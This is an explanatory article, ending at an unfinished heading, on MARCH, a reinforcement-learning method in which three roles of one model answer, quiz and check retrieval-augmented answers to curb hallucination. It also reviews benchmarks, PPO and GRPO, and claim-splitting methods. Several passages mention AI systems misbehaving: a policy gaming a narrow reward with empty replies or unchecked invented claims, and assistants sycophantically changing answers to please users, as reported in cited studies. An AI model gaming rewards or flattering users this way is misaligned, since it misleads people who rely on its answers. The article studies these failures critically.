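# Multi-agent self-checking trained by reinforcement learning against hallucination in retrieval-augmented language models

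## Unsupported claims in retrieval-augmented answers, and how they were checked before

Multi-agent self-checking trains a language model to keep its answers within the documents it is given. One copy of the model answers a question, other copies turn that answer into small factual questions and look up the facts again, and reinforcement learning adjusts the model according to whether the two sets of facts agree. *MARCH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), published at the Association for Computational Linguistics' meeting in July 2026, describes a system of this kind built in Alibaba's Qwen application team. The method targets one kind of hallucination in particular, statements that the supplied documents do not support.

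An ordinary language model answers from what it learned in training. A retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system first searches a collection, such as a company's files, a medical database or the web, and puts the passages it finds into the model's prompt along with the question. According to *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2025), developers first used retrieval to fill gaps in a model's knowledge, and later also to keep that knowledge current and to let readers trace an answer to its source. The survey finds the first formal use of "hallucination" in research on automatic summarisation, where it meant content unfaithful to the input document. RAG has brought that older sense back into use.

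Suppose someone asks when the fictional Harwick footbridge reopened and what the repairs cost. The search step returns a newspaper report that the bridge closed in March 2021 after inspectors found corroded cables, and a council notice that gives the reopening date as 14 May 2022 and the cost as £2.4 million. The model answers that the bridge reopened on 14 May 2022 after repairs costing £4.2 million, and that the national government paid. The date matches the notice, but the other two claims are unsupported because the notice contradicts the cost and neither passage mentions who paid.

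Those claims could still be true even though the documents don't support them. The national government may have paid, and the model may have picked up the fact in training. A claim that matches the documents can also be false. If the council misprinted its own figure and the repairs cost £4.2 million, a model that copied "£2.4 million" would have given the user a false figure. Faithfulness is agreement with the documents supplied, so a checker can test it using only those documents and the answer. Testing whether a claim is true usually takes more evidence, which is why most of the automatic checks used with RAG test only faithfulness.

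### How often strong models do it

A model can add unsupported claims even when the prompt contains the right document. Vectara, a company that sells retrieval software and hallucination detectors, measured this in about November 2025 by having models summarise more than 7,700 articles, some as long as 32,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The prompt told each model to use only the passage and not to infer. Vectara's own detector, HHEM, scored each summary from 0 to 1, and any summary below 0.5 counted as a hallucination. Google's newly released Gemini 3 Pro had a hallucination rate of 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok-4 and DeepSeek-R1 all exceeded 10%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, had the lowest rate at 3.3%, so general ability is evidently a poor predictor of how often a model hallucinates in this task. Rates were higher for longer and more difficult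 articles.

These figures depend on the detector, and Vectara has a commercial interest in the problem. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), several of them Vectara staff, tested an open version of HHEM in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* and found it far from reliable. They proposed another judge, FaithJudge, which prompts OpenAI's o3-mini-high with other answers based on the same source, in which people have already marked the hallucinations. Hallucination rates on the *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) range from 6.26% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 20.74% for Qwen2.5-72B, with GPT-4o at 15.85%.

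Those numbers probably overstate how often models hallucinate in everyday use, because Tamber and colleagues built the test from articles on which detectors had disagreed and sources on which at least one earlier model had hallucinated. But the numbers also leave out hallucinations that FaithJudge fails to detect. On one set of human-labelled summaries, it missed 74 of the 396 that annotators had marked as containing unwanted hallucinations. A fair estimate is that strong models of 2025 hallucinate in between a few per cent and a fifth of answers, depending on the documents and the judge. Newer models may do better, though the Gemini 3 Pro result is a reason not to assume so.

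### Earlier checks

The oldest automatic checks came from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. An entailment classifier can check faithfulness by taking the document as the first text and a sentence of the answer as the second. SummaC (2022) did this sentence by sentence and combined the scores. A lack of training data limited these checks, because people had labelled few hallucinations by hand. To create more data for MiniCheck (2024), Tang, Laban and Durrett had GPT-4 write synthetic examples of unsupported claims, then trained a small classifier on them.

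How well that works depends on the size of the classifier and on what it reads. Tamber and colleagues compared detectors on four datasets by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of faithful texts a detector passes and the share of unfaithful ones it catches, so guessing scores 50%. A MiniCheck model with 355 million parameters averaged 62.5% when it read whole summaries and 68.8% when another model first split each summary into separate claims. A version with 7 billion parameters did worse with split summaries, dropping from 73.5% to 71.2%. Splitting an answer into claims, as MARCH also does, therefore does not always make a detector more accurate, though it does show which claim failed.

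SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul, Liusie and Gales introduced in 2023, checks an answer without using any documents. It samples several more replies to the same question, with some randomness in the wording, and measures how far they agree with the original. The idea is that the model will repeat a fact it has learnt well but vary a detail it has invented. If five replies about the footbridge give the same date but variously name the government, the council and a lottery fund as the payer, the payer is suspect. The method misses mistakes that the model makes every time. It also doesn't compare the answer with the retrieved documents, which is the useful comparison in RAG.

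Self-RAG (Asai et al., 2023) made checking part of generation. It trained a model to insert reflection tokens into its text, which marked four things: whether to search for more evidence, whether a retrieved passage was relevant, whether the passage supported the sentence just written (fully, partly or not at all), and how useful the answer was. A separate critic model, trained on GPT-4's labels, had added these tokens to the training text, and the writer learnt to predict them like any other word. When answering, the system could generate several candidate continuations and prefer those whose tokens indicated support. Self-RAG was an early case of the same model both writing and checking. However, its tokens could be only about as good as the critic's labels, and the model generated each one with its own sentence in its context.

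The next method was the LLM judge, a general-purpose language model that is given the question, the documents and the answer in a prompt and asked for a verdict. It needs no special training, and developers can change its standard by editing the prompt. Some versions, such as RAGAS and FActScore, break the answer into claims before judging them. LLM judges are the usual choice today, although the best of them averaged only 77.4% balanced accuracy in the comparison by Tamber and colleagues. Li, Zhang and colleagues think part of this weakness arises because the answer biases the judge towards agreeing with it instead of relying on the evidence.

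A second criticism of checking answers after they are written explains the turn to reinforcement learning. A checker can flag an answer, filter it out or send it back, but the model that wrote it stays the same and will make the same kind of mistake again. Changing the model requires using the result of the check in training.

### Reinforcement learning, as far as checking needs it

A language model produces text one token at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token at each step. In reinforcement learning, this rule for assigning probabilities is called the policy, written $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ is the model's weights. Given a question $x$ and documents $D$, the policy produces a sampled response $y$ by drawing each token at random according to these probabilities, so the same prompt can yield different answers. A reward function then gives the response a number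 $R(y)$. In the simplest case, the reward is 1 if the documents support everything in the answer and 0 otherwise. Training adjusts the weights to maximize the average reward.

The main advantage of reinforcement learning over supervised training, where the model imitates examples, is that nobody needs to write a model answer. It needs only a way to score the model's responses. Because the score does not identify which words to change, the basic method uses many thousands of samples, making the tokens of well-scored responses more probable and the tokens of badly scored ones less so.

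"Well-scored" has to mean better than expected. An answer that earns 1 on an easy question, where nearly every sample earns 1, teaches little; the same reward on a question that the model usually gets wrong is worth a good deal. The advantage $A$ is the reward minus an estimate of what the policy would normally have earned. Each update follows the direction

$$\sum_t A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, D, y_{<t}),$$

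where $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. The gradient term points towards weights that make the token more likely, and the advantage sets how far to move and whether to move forwards or backwards.

The two algorithms that matter here differ in how they obtain the estimate. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2017 and which MARCH uses, trains a second network, the critic, to predict the eventual reward from any point in a response. If the critic predicts 0.3 and the answer receives a reward of 1, the advantage is roughly 0.7; if the reward is 0, it is about −0.3. Generalised advantage estimation then uses the critic's predictions at different points in the response to spread the final reward over individual tokens. PPO also limits each update, because otherwise a single batch that scored well by chance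 could ruin the policy. It compares a token's probability under the new weights with its probability under the weights that generated the sample. Once the ratio has moved past a set margin (often 20%) in the direction the advantage favours, that token no longer contributes to the update.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), from a 2024 paper on mathematical reasoning by Shao and colleagues at DeepSeek, does without the critic. It samples a group of responses to the same question and compares them with one another:

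$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)},$$

where $G$ is the number of responses in the group and "std" their standard deviation. Suppose that four answers to the footbridge question earn 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the supported answer gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each of the others about −0.58. Every token in a response shares that one number. This saves the memory and trouble of a second network, at the price of several samples for every question. It also has a blind spot: if all four answers fail, or all four succeed, every advantage is zero and the question teaches the model nothing about the reward.

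Both algorithms usually carry a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Trainers keep a frozen copy of that model, the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and subtract from the objective a multiple $\beta$ of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta / \pi_{\text{ref}})$ over text that the current policy produces. The divergence is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows as the current policy favours text that the reference policy would rarely write. Trainers add the penalty because any reward measures the goal imperfectly. For example, a reward based only on checking for unsupported claims would give full marks to a model that replied to every question with an empty pleasantry, since such a reply contains no unsupported claims. The penalty discourages the policy from drifting towards such replies, but only weakly if $\beta$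 is small.

### Several agents in one set of weights

MARCH uses one model for all three of its agents. Each agent is a role, meaning a separate call to the model with its own instructions, input and output. Li, Zhang and colleagues represent each role as the same policy $\pi_\theta$ under a different system prompt, the standing instruction that comes before the input. The arrangement is multi-agent because the calls do not share a context. When a single call writes an answer and then comments on it, every word of the comment depends on the answer. With separate calls, the designer chooses what passes from one role to the next and can withhold the answer from the role that checks it.

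Because the three roles share weights, an update computed from one role's output changes all of them, so training the model to check answers can also alter how it writes them, for better or worse. Sharing weights also takes less compute and storage than training and keeping three models. But the roles' judgments are not independent: if the model habitually misreads a certain kind of table, it may misread it in every role. The system can accurately be called one model with three prompts, though the label matters less than what information each call receives.

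### Four benchmarks

Four public tests recur in this field, and they do not all test the same skill. RAGTruth contains answers by six older models, from GPT-3.5 to Mistral-7B, on summarisation, question answering and writing business overviews from structured data. Human annotators marked the hallucinations in these answers, and RAGTruth scores a detector by its agreement with those marks. FaithBench scores detectors in the same way. It has ten summaries for each of 75 articles, and the ten models that wrote the summaries include newer ones such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its annotators separated "unwanted" hallucinations from questionable cases and from "benign" hallucinations, which are absent from the article but supported by general knowledge.

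In FACTS Grounding, a model answers a request from a long document in a field such as medicine, finance or law, and three LLM judges from different companies decide whether the document supports the whole response. The benchmark is now one of four parts of the suite in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), which keeps some prompts private so that developers cannot tune their models to them. ContextualJudgeBench tests models as judges. It gives a model 2,000 pairs of responses and measures how often it picks the better one on grounds such as faithfulness, completeness, conciseness or a proper refusal to answer.

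RAGTruth and FaithBench are also used to test new models. Tamber and colleagues have new models write answers from the same sources and then count the hallucinations, and Li, Zhang and colleagues test MARCH this way too. The human annotations cover only the original answers, so these scores depend on which judge evaluates the new ones.

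## How one answer passes through the three agents

Training has the same shortage of labels as testing. A model under reinforcement learning writes thousands of new answers, and no annotator has labeled the facts in any of them. Li and colleagues begin with the ideal case, in which an annotator does label them. For an answer $y$ that contains the factual statements $a_1, \dots, a_n$, the annotator looks up each correct value $a_i^*$ in the documents, and the reward depends on whether every $a_i$ equals its $a_i^*$.

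MARCH makes this comparison without the annotator. The model itself looks up the second value, written $\hat{a}_i$, where the hat marks an estimate. Training can then use any collection of questions and documents, but a match no longer proves that a statement is right, because the model may misread a document the same way in both roles. The model can also fail a good answer if it misreads the document only while checking.

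### Three calls to one model

Each training example goes through three calls to the same model $\pi_\theta$, in a fixed order:

$$
\begin{aligned}
y &\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, D, s_{\text{solve}}) \\
\tau &\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid y, s_{\text{propose}}), \qquad \{(q_i, a_i)\}_{i=1}^{n} = Q(\tau) \\
\lambda &\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid \{q_i\}_{i=1}^{n}, D, s_{\text{check}}), \qquad \{\hat{a}_i\}_{i=1}^{n} = A(\lambda)
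\end{aligned}
$$

The first line describes the Solver, the second the Proposer and the third the Checker. The three $s$ terms are their system prompts. The Proposer's raw text is $\tau$ and the Checker's is $\lambda$, and the functions $Q$ and $A$ extract the questions and answers from that text. Everything the model sees in a call is to the right of the vertical bar, so the main design choice is what to include there for each agent.

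| Role | Receives | Produces | Does not receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver | Question $x$, documents $D$ | Answer $y$ | Any information about the later check |
| Proposer | Answer $y$ | Pairs $(q_i, a_i)$: a question and the value that $y$ gives for it | Documents $D$, question $x$ |
| Checker | Questions $q_i$, documents $D$ | Evidence and a fresh value $\hat{a}_i$ for each question | Answer $y$, values $a_i$, question $x$ |

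The Solver works like an ordinary RAG system. Under its two-sentence prompt, it must answer strictly from the passages, without adding outside knowledge or inferring details they do not give.

The Proposer turns the answer into a short quiz with an answer key. Because it has no documents, it cannot correct a figure while copying it, so $a_i$ should record what the Solver wrote, mistakes included. It doesn't have the user's question either, because the published template has a slot only for the response, even though the prompt mentions a "user query". Each quiz question therefore has to draw its context from the answer. That works for a long answer that names its subject but works badly for a terse one. If the Solver replies only "£2.4 million", the Proposer cannot tell what cost that much.

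The Checker answers the quiz questions without seeing the Solver's answers, so that they cannot sway its reading of the documents. It gets all the questions in one call, along with the same documents that the Solver had, many of which are irrelevant. In MuSiQue, one of the question sets used for training, each question comes with about 20 documents totalling some 11,000 words, and 88% of the documents are irrelevant to it. Li and colleagues sample several replies from the Checker and take the majority answer to each question as $\hat{a}_i$. Voting reduces chance errors, but it does not correct a misreading that appears in most of the replies.

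In the last step, a program compares each $a_i$ with its $\hat{a}_i$, without using a language model. The answer earns 0 if every pair matches and −1 otherwise.

### Questions about numbers only

Li and colleagues' general description has the Proposer break the answer into factual claims of any kind, but their implementation focuses on numbers because models working with data-heavy documents often misquote or alter figures. The published prompt requires a question for every "critical number" in the answer and does not cover claims without a number. It also does not define "critical", so the model decides which figures deserve a question.

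The questions must follow two rules. First, a question must include enough context for the number to be its only correct answer. The prompt illustrates this with an invented sentence about 50 people taking the bar exam in Beijing in 2025. Asking how many people will take the exam in the Beijing area in 2025 is acceptable, but leaving out Beijing makes the question ambiguous. Second, the answer must be a bare integer or decimal, with no percentage sign, "k" for thousands, range or spelt-out number.

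Under matching rules, the Checker must state its evidence before each answer, stick to what the materials explicitly mention, and reply with a bare number or "Cannot answer". The example in its prompt reuses the bar exam. The reference material gives a figure only for 2024, so the Checker answers 50 for 2024 and "Cannot answer" for 2025. Because "Cannot answer" never equals a number, a figure that appears nowhere in the documents fails MARCH's check in the same way as one that contradicts them.

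The footbridge answer from the previous section has a correct date, a miscopied cost and an invented payer. A Proposer following the rules might ask in which year the bridge reopened (2022), on which day of May (14), and how many million pounds the repairs cost (4.2). The Checker reads the council notice and replies 2022, 14 and 2.4. The third pair differs, so the answer earns −1. No question covers who paid, so if the Solver had copied the cost correctly and still invented the payer, all three pairs would match and the answer would earn the full reward.

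The restriction helps in practice because a program can compare two bare numbers exactly. For a quiz question about who paid for the repairs, $a_i$ might be "the national government" and $\hat{a}_i$ "central government funds", and an exact comparison would not show whether the two mean the same. An LLM judge could decide, but MARCH was built to replace that kind of component.

It also causes problems beyond the claims it skips. A figure such as "more than 50%" has no bare-number form, and a range has to become two questions or none. Units must go into the question, since "£2.4 million" could become either 2.4 or 2400000. Calculated figures can also be marked wrong when they are right. Suppose the documents give the cost of the steelwork and the cost of the cables, and the Solver adds them correctly. A Checker that follows its prompt strictly has to reply "Cannot answer", because no document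 contains the total, and the correct sum then counts as a mismatch. Li and colleagues list faulty arithmetic among the errors they want to reduce, but these prompts would discourage correct arithmetic too. They may have intended this, since the Solver's prompt already forbids inference.

### The Guadeloupe case

Li and colleagues print one full example from a training step. The user asks for the clinical presentation of "Parkinsonism with dementia of Guadeloupe syndrome", and the documents are eight medical texts about an unusual form of parkinsonism on the Caribbean island of Guadeloupe.

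*Tauopathy and Movement Disorders*, a clinical review, describes two groups of patients. The first has a condition like progressive supranuclear palsy (PSP), a brain disease that affects balance and eye movements. These patients fall early and have trouble moving their eyes, but they also show frequent tremor, hallucinations and dysautonomia (failure of automatic functions such as blood pressure control). The second group has a parkinsonism-dementia complex (PDC), with dementia and hallucinations. Neither group responds to levodopa, the standard drug for Parkinson's disease.

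The Solver's answer has seven points:

1. The parkinsonism resists levodopa.
2. Patients have a dementia of the frontal and subcortical type, with hallucinations (52–59%), dysautonomia (50%) and tremor (>50%).
3. Some patients have abnormal eye movements, though those in the PDC group may not.
4. Jerky tremor and cortical myoclonus, meaning sudden jerks that originate in the brain's cortex, are prominent, the myoclonus in 89% of cases.
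5. REM sleep behaviour disorder, in which people act out their dreams, affects 78% and often begins years before the other symptoms.
6. Brain scans show shrinkage, an enlarged third ventricle and changes in the basal ganglia, and there is neuron loss with deposits of the protein tau.
7. Eating more soursop, a fruit containing the toxin annonacin, is significantly associated with the syndrome.

From this the Proposer writes five questions, and the Checker answers all five.

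| Subject of the question | $a_i$ | $\hat{a}_i$ | Evidence that the Checker cites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations, lower figure | 52 | 52 | Document 5, on PDC patients |
| Hallucinations, upper figure | 59 | 59 | Document 3, on patients with the PSP-like syndrome |
| Dysautonomia | 50 | 50 | Document 3, on patients with "Guadeloupe syndrome" |
| Cortical myoclonus | 89 | 89 | Document 8, on "Gd-PSP" patients |
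| REM sleep behaviour disorder | 78 | 78 | Document 1, on "Gd-PSP" patients |

Every pair matches, so the answer earns 0 under the reward rule, the highest possible score. Li and colleagues cut most of the text from the documents they print, so the evidence column is based on the Checker's account of them.

Four of the seven points, on levodopa, eye movements, brain imaging and soursop, get no check, and the other three get only a partial one. No question covers the claim that the sleep disorder often comes years before the other symptoms, or the "more than 50%" figure for tremor, presumably because that isn't a bare number. Several of the unchecked statements, including levodopa resistance and the enlarged third ventricle, agree with *Tauopathy and Movement Disorders*, so there is no reason to think the answer is mostly wrong. But MARCH could not have detected an error in them. If the Solver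 had written that patients respond well to levodopa, the questions could still have covered only the same five numbers, and the answer would have received the same 0.

The hallucination figure is more troubling, because the pipeline did check it. In the answer, "hallucinations (52–59%)" reads as a range for the syndrome as a whole. According to the Checker's evidence, the documents give 52% for one group of patients and 59% for the other, and the Solver joined the two figures with a dash. If both figures are right, the rate for the two groups combined must lie between them, but the range is still the kind of inference that the Solver's prompt forbids, and it hides a distinction that a doctor would want. If the user was asking only about the dementia complex, the 59% does not belong in the answer, and neither the Proposer nor the Checker was given the user's question to compare it with.

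The error got through because of how the Proposer dealt with the range. It could not enter "52–59" as an answer, so it asked for the "lower percentage range" of patients with hallucinations and then for the upper one. Both questions assume that a range exists. They also arrived in the same call, so the Checker had to produce a lower and a higher figure for a single symptom, and the documents contained two figures that fitted. In its written evidence for the first question, the Checker attributes 52% to PDC patients and then describes it as the lower percentage range "mentioned for Guadeloupe syndrome". This is enough to expose the mistake, but the comparison uses only the number at the end.

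Hiding the answer from the Checker did not help, because the questions repeated the part of the answer that was wrong. Different wording would have helped. If the Proposer had asked what range the documents give for all patients with the syndrome, a careful Checker should have replied "Cannot answer". The Checker would have replied 52 to a question about the percentage of PDC patients with hallucinations, but the Proposer could not have written that question, because the answer never linked the figure to PDC.

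The question about the sleep disorder had a different fault. The Solver had given its 78% for "Guadeloupean atypical parkinsonism (Gd-PSP)", and the Proposer replaced this with "Guadeloupe syndrome". The change may have done no harm here, because it is unclear whether the 78% and the 89% cover all the patients or only the PSP-like group. Document 1 uses "Gd-PSP" for Guadeloupean atypical parkinsonism in general, whereas *Tauopathy and Movement Disorders* uses it only for the PSP-like group. But when a question omits the group, the check cannot detect a figure assigned to the wrong one. The first rule in the Proposer's prompt is meant to prevent this, but no later step tests whether the Proposer followed it.

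One printed case can't show how often such things happen. Li and colleagues present it to illustrate the agents' outputs and do not discuss the range.

### Statements and triplets instead of questions

Most systems that split an answer keep the pieces as statements. The best-known is FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023 to score long texts such as biographies. It breaks a text into atomic facts, short sentences that each contain one piece of information, and reports the share supported by a source such as Wikipedia. RefChecker, which Amazon researchers introduced in 2024, breaks the text into triplets of subject, relation and object, and labels each as entailed by the reference text, contradicted by it, or neither.

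For the footbridge answer, FActScore's method would produce three sentences, ending with "The national government paid for the repairs to the Harwick footbridge." RefChecker's would produce something like (national government, paid for, footbridge repairs). Both include the invented payer, which MARCH's questions leave out. For the Guadeloupe answer, both methods would produce entries for levodopa, the eye movements, the scans and soursop.

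They would also avoid splitting the claim that between 52% and 59% of patients with Guadeloupe syndrome have hallucinations. A verifier comparing that sentence with Documents 3 and 5 could detect that neither contains the range, but it might equally accept the sentence because both numbers appear in the documents. Triplets represent plain relations well but qualifications less well. For example, "often preceding parkinsonism symptoms by years" is hard to fit into three slots without losing the "often".

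A verifier that checks statements or triplets can't be blinded to the Solver's value, because the value is part of the claim it has to judge. MARCH uses questions mainly because they can leave the value out. Questions could in principle cover every kind of claim, and the general description of MARCH allows for this, but that would bring back the problem of comparing free-text answers. For now, checking with the answer hidden is limited to numbers, whereas statements and triplets allow nearly everything to be checked.

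A statement also allows a more informative verdict. In *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), one model rewrites the answer as independently verifiable statements, and a second labels each statement as supported, irrelevant, unverifiable or non-factual. Only supported statements pass, and the other three labels show why a statement failed. MARCH's Checker also distinguishes some kinds of failure, since it can return "Cannot answer" or a conflicting number, but the reward treats the two alike.

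Those labels serve to set a threshold, and once the threshold is in place the system filters new answers with something much cheaper. It scores a claim $c$ by

$$R(c) = \max_{d \in D} \big[\, \text{sim}(x, d) \cdot \text{sim}(c, d) \,\big]_{+},$$

where "sim" is the cosine similarity between embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, and the plus sign turns negative values into zero. A claim scores well if at least one document is close in meaning both to the claim and to the user's question. No model reads the claim against the document at this stage. The sentences "the repairs cost £4.2 million" and "the repairs cost £2.4 million" differ by two swapped digits, so their embeddings are probably very close, and a score of this kind would have trouble separating them. MARCH is at its best on precisely that sort of error.

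### What splitting loses

Any method that cuts an answer into pieces can damage its meaning, most simply by leaving a pronoun without its noun. *CREDENCE* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about Albert Einstein publishing special relativity in 1905 and receiving a Nobel Prize in 1921. Cutting the sentence at "and" leaves a second claim that begins with "He", which nobody can check without the first. After the split, CREDENCE therefore checks for problems such as missing names, claims that still contain more than one proposition, and near-duplicates, which it defines as pairs whose embeddings have a cosine similarity of 0.92 or more. The two Einstein claims score 0.41, so they count as distinct. A repair step then replaces "He" with "Albert Einstein". A similar step in MARCH could have compared the sleep-disorder question with the sentence it came from and restored the missing group.

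The damage seems uncommon when the splitter is good. *VetScore* (2026), a paper on a method for checking long veterinary answers, compared 120 randomly chosen segments with the claims its system had drawn from them and found problems in 11 (9%). In five the meaning had shifted slightly, three were not fully split, two contained an unresolved reference like the bare "He", and one produced an uninformative claim. None of the 120 had lost a claim or gained an invented one. Correcting the faulty splits by hand and rerunning the check changed scores by 0.07 on average for the affected segments and by 0.006 over the whole sample.

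That is reassuring for statement-based methods, although with a sample of 120 the true rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 16%. The result applies only partly to MARCH. VetScore's splitter tries to cover the whole text, and the researchers found no omissions, whereas MARCH's Proposer omits every claim without a number because its prompt requires only numerical claims. A bad split also matters more in MARCH. When a system averages over many claims, one distorted claim barely changes the result, but MARCH gives a single verdict on the whole answer, so one badly worded question can turn a pass into a fail. If each of five questions had an independent 9% chance of a flaw that serious, about 38% of otherwise sound answers would fail. The real share should be lower if most flaws are as harmless as VetScore's were, but Li and colleagues give no error rate for the Proposer, and the model they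 mainly train has only 8 billion parameters.

Splitting claims too little also causes problems. The error analysis in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes recurring cases in which a multipart claim was left whole and passed because the evidence supported part of it. MARCH's questions are small, so this rarely happens with a single question, but it does happen with the answer as a whole. The 78% for the sleep disorder matches, and the reward also covers the rest of that sentence, including the claim about symptoms appearing years earlier.

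*Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) cites three earlier studies which found that splitting a text into smaller pieces does not reliably improve verification, and that the effect varies with the text's length and the verifier's strength. This fits the comparison by Tamber and colleagues, in which splitting helped a small MiniCheck model and hurt a larger one. The 2025 paper proposes adjusting the splitting to the verifier. In its experiments, a verifier's confidence rose and fell with its accuracy across datasets, claim sizes and models. Because confidence can be measured without labelled data, it can be used to choose how finely to split. In MARCH, the instructions for dividing the answer stay the same throughout training, although the Checker is also being trained and may grow stronger from one update to the next.

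## Hiding the answer from the checker

Li and colleagues hide the answer from the Checker because they expect a model that has read an answer to agree with it too easily. They think an LLM judge attends to whether the answer is coherent instead of tracing each statement back to a document, so it misses errors that fit into a fluent text. They call this confirmation bias, the term psychologists use for people's tendency to favour evidence that fits what they already believe.

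In the footbridge example, a judge that has just read "repairs costing £4.2 million" may find a sum in millions in the council notice and accept the claim without comparing the digits. A Checker given the question but not the answer must take a figure from the notice.

Hiding the answer doesn't prevent misreadings that the Solver and the Checker share, so its value depends on how many of the missed errors occur because seeing the answer sways the Checker. The evidence for this influence is weaker than Li and colleagues suggest.

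### The studies cited for the bias

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five AI assistants, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2. They define sycophancy as seeking a person's approval in unwanted ways. In one test, they asked factual questions and sometimes added that the user had a particular answer in mind but was really not sure. Suggesting a wrong answer cut accuracy by up to 27%, with Llama 2 affected most and GPT-4 least.

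Another of their tests is closer to a judging task. The assistants commented on arguments, poems and solutions to maths problems, and were more positive when the user claimed to like the text or to have written it. But the assistants saw the text in every condition, so the test did not measure the effect of seeing it.

That difference matters because Sharma and colleagues trace sycophancy partly to training on human preferences. In their analysis of 15,000 pairs of responses, agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which response people preferred. A judge checking an unsigned answer against documents has no user whose views it could agree with. The assistants tested also had no documents to consult, whereas a RAG checker can look the fact up.

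Later work on sycophancy makes the link to checking look even weaker. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, measured sycophancy in 13 versions of open models from different stages of training. The tendency to drop a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent from the base models, which had learnt only to predict text, but present in every model with further training. MARCH starts from a model with such training, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, so it may well have this weakness. But its Checker has not stated an answer before it reads the questions, and nobody objects to what it writes. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, reviewed how researchers measure sycophancy and found it hard to separate from related behaviour, which is another reason not to equate it with confirmation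 bias.

Li and colleagues also cite *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) for the claim that showing a verifier everything at once undermines it. Seo and colleagues tested 12 general language models and MiniCheck on statements from 14 datasets. Each model received a document and a statement and decided whether the document supported the statement. The models always saw the statement, so the experiment can't show what happens when it is hidden from a verifier. The paper's conclusions instead concern faulty labels, the benefit of worked examples in the prompt, and small verifiers' trouble with multi-step reasoning.

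One of their results does look like a bias towards agreement, but the way the statements were selected could explain it. On a set of 159 statements that annotators found ambiguous, GPT-4o without worked examples accepted between 83% and 91% in each of the four main categories of ambiguity. A statement entered this set only if at least one of four models, including GPT-4o, had disagreed with the dataset's original label. Most of those labels must have been "not supported", since OpenAI's o1 accepted more than 80% of the statements but scored very badly against the labels. The set therefore consists largely of statements that a labeller had rejected and a model had accepted.

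Adding nine worked examples to the prompt also lowered GPT-4o's acceptance rate to between 56% and 67%, even though the model could still see the statement. A better prompt can evidently make a judge less lenient.

Neither study measures the effect that Li and colleagues describe. Sharma and colleagues make the effect plausible by showing that a wrong suggestion in the prompt can override what a model knows. Measuring it would require giving the same model the same documents twice, once with the claim and once with a question that leaves the claim out.

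### Chain-of-Verification

Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) tested something close to this, though without documents. In *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, they had Llama 65B write a draft, write questions about the facts in it, answer those questions from memory, and then revise the draft.

The Chain-of-Verification paper compares several ways for a model to answer questions that check its own draft. In the joint version, the model writes the questions and answers together, with the draft in the prompt. The two-step version answers the questions in a new prompt that leaves out the draft. The factored version also leaves out the draft, and it gives each question its own prompt so that one answer cannot influence the next. MARCH's Checker is most like the two-step version because it receives all the questions in one call.

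| Task | Measure | Draft alone | Joint | Two-step | Factored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists of people, by profession and birthplace (56 questions) | Precision | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Lists from Wikipedia categories (55 questions) | Precision | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Questions with several short answers (418 questions) | F1 | 0.39 | 0.46 | – | 0.48 |
| Biographies | FActScore | 55.9 | 60.8 | – | 63.7 |

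Precision is the share of the model's answers that are right, and F1 combines it with recall, the share of the right answers that the model found. On all four tasks, the versions that hid the draft did better than the joint version. Dhuliawala and colleagues conclude that a model tends to repeat its own mistakes when they are in its context, which is close to the argument for MARCH.

The differences are small, though. Checking with the draft in view had already raised the biography score by 4.9 points, and hiding the draft added another 2.9. On the questions with several short answers, precision was 0.50 with or without the draft, so the whole improvement came from recall. The lists are also short. On the first task, the average number of names per question implies that the joint version gave about 23 right names out of 78 and the two-step version about 21 out of 59, a difference that chance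 could easily produce.

A yes/no question contains the claim being checked ("Was she born in Boston?"), while an open question leaves it out ("Where was she born?"). On the Wikipedia categories, the factored version reached a precision of 0.22 with open questions and 0.19 with yes/no questions, while the joint version reached 0.15 with both. We would expect this pattern if seeing the claim lowers precision, because the joint version has the draft in the prompt whichever kind of question is used. But a difference of 0.03 on 55 questions is weak evidence.

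Asking narrow questions and explicitly comparing the new answers with the draft may both matter more than hiding the draft. Narrow questions are easier to answer. Only about 17% of the names in Llama's original lists were right, but it answered about 70% of the individual questions about those names correctly. When Dhuliawala and colleagues added the explicit comparison, the biography score rose from 63.7 to 71.4, a much larger gain than hiding the draft had brought. The comparison still requires new answers that are not copies of the draft, so comparing and hiding depend on each other. MARCH also uses narrow questions and an explicit comparison.

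These results come from one model from early 2023, and they provide little evidence about the size of the effect in a RAG system. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that Chain-of-Verification can validate a wrong answer when the model has no outside information. MARCH's Checker can read documents. That should improve its answers, but it may also make blinding less useful, because a model that can read the right figure has less need to rely on the draft.

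### The run that MARCH lacks

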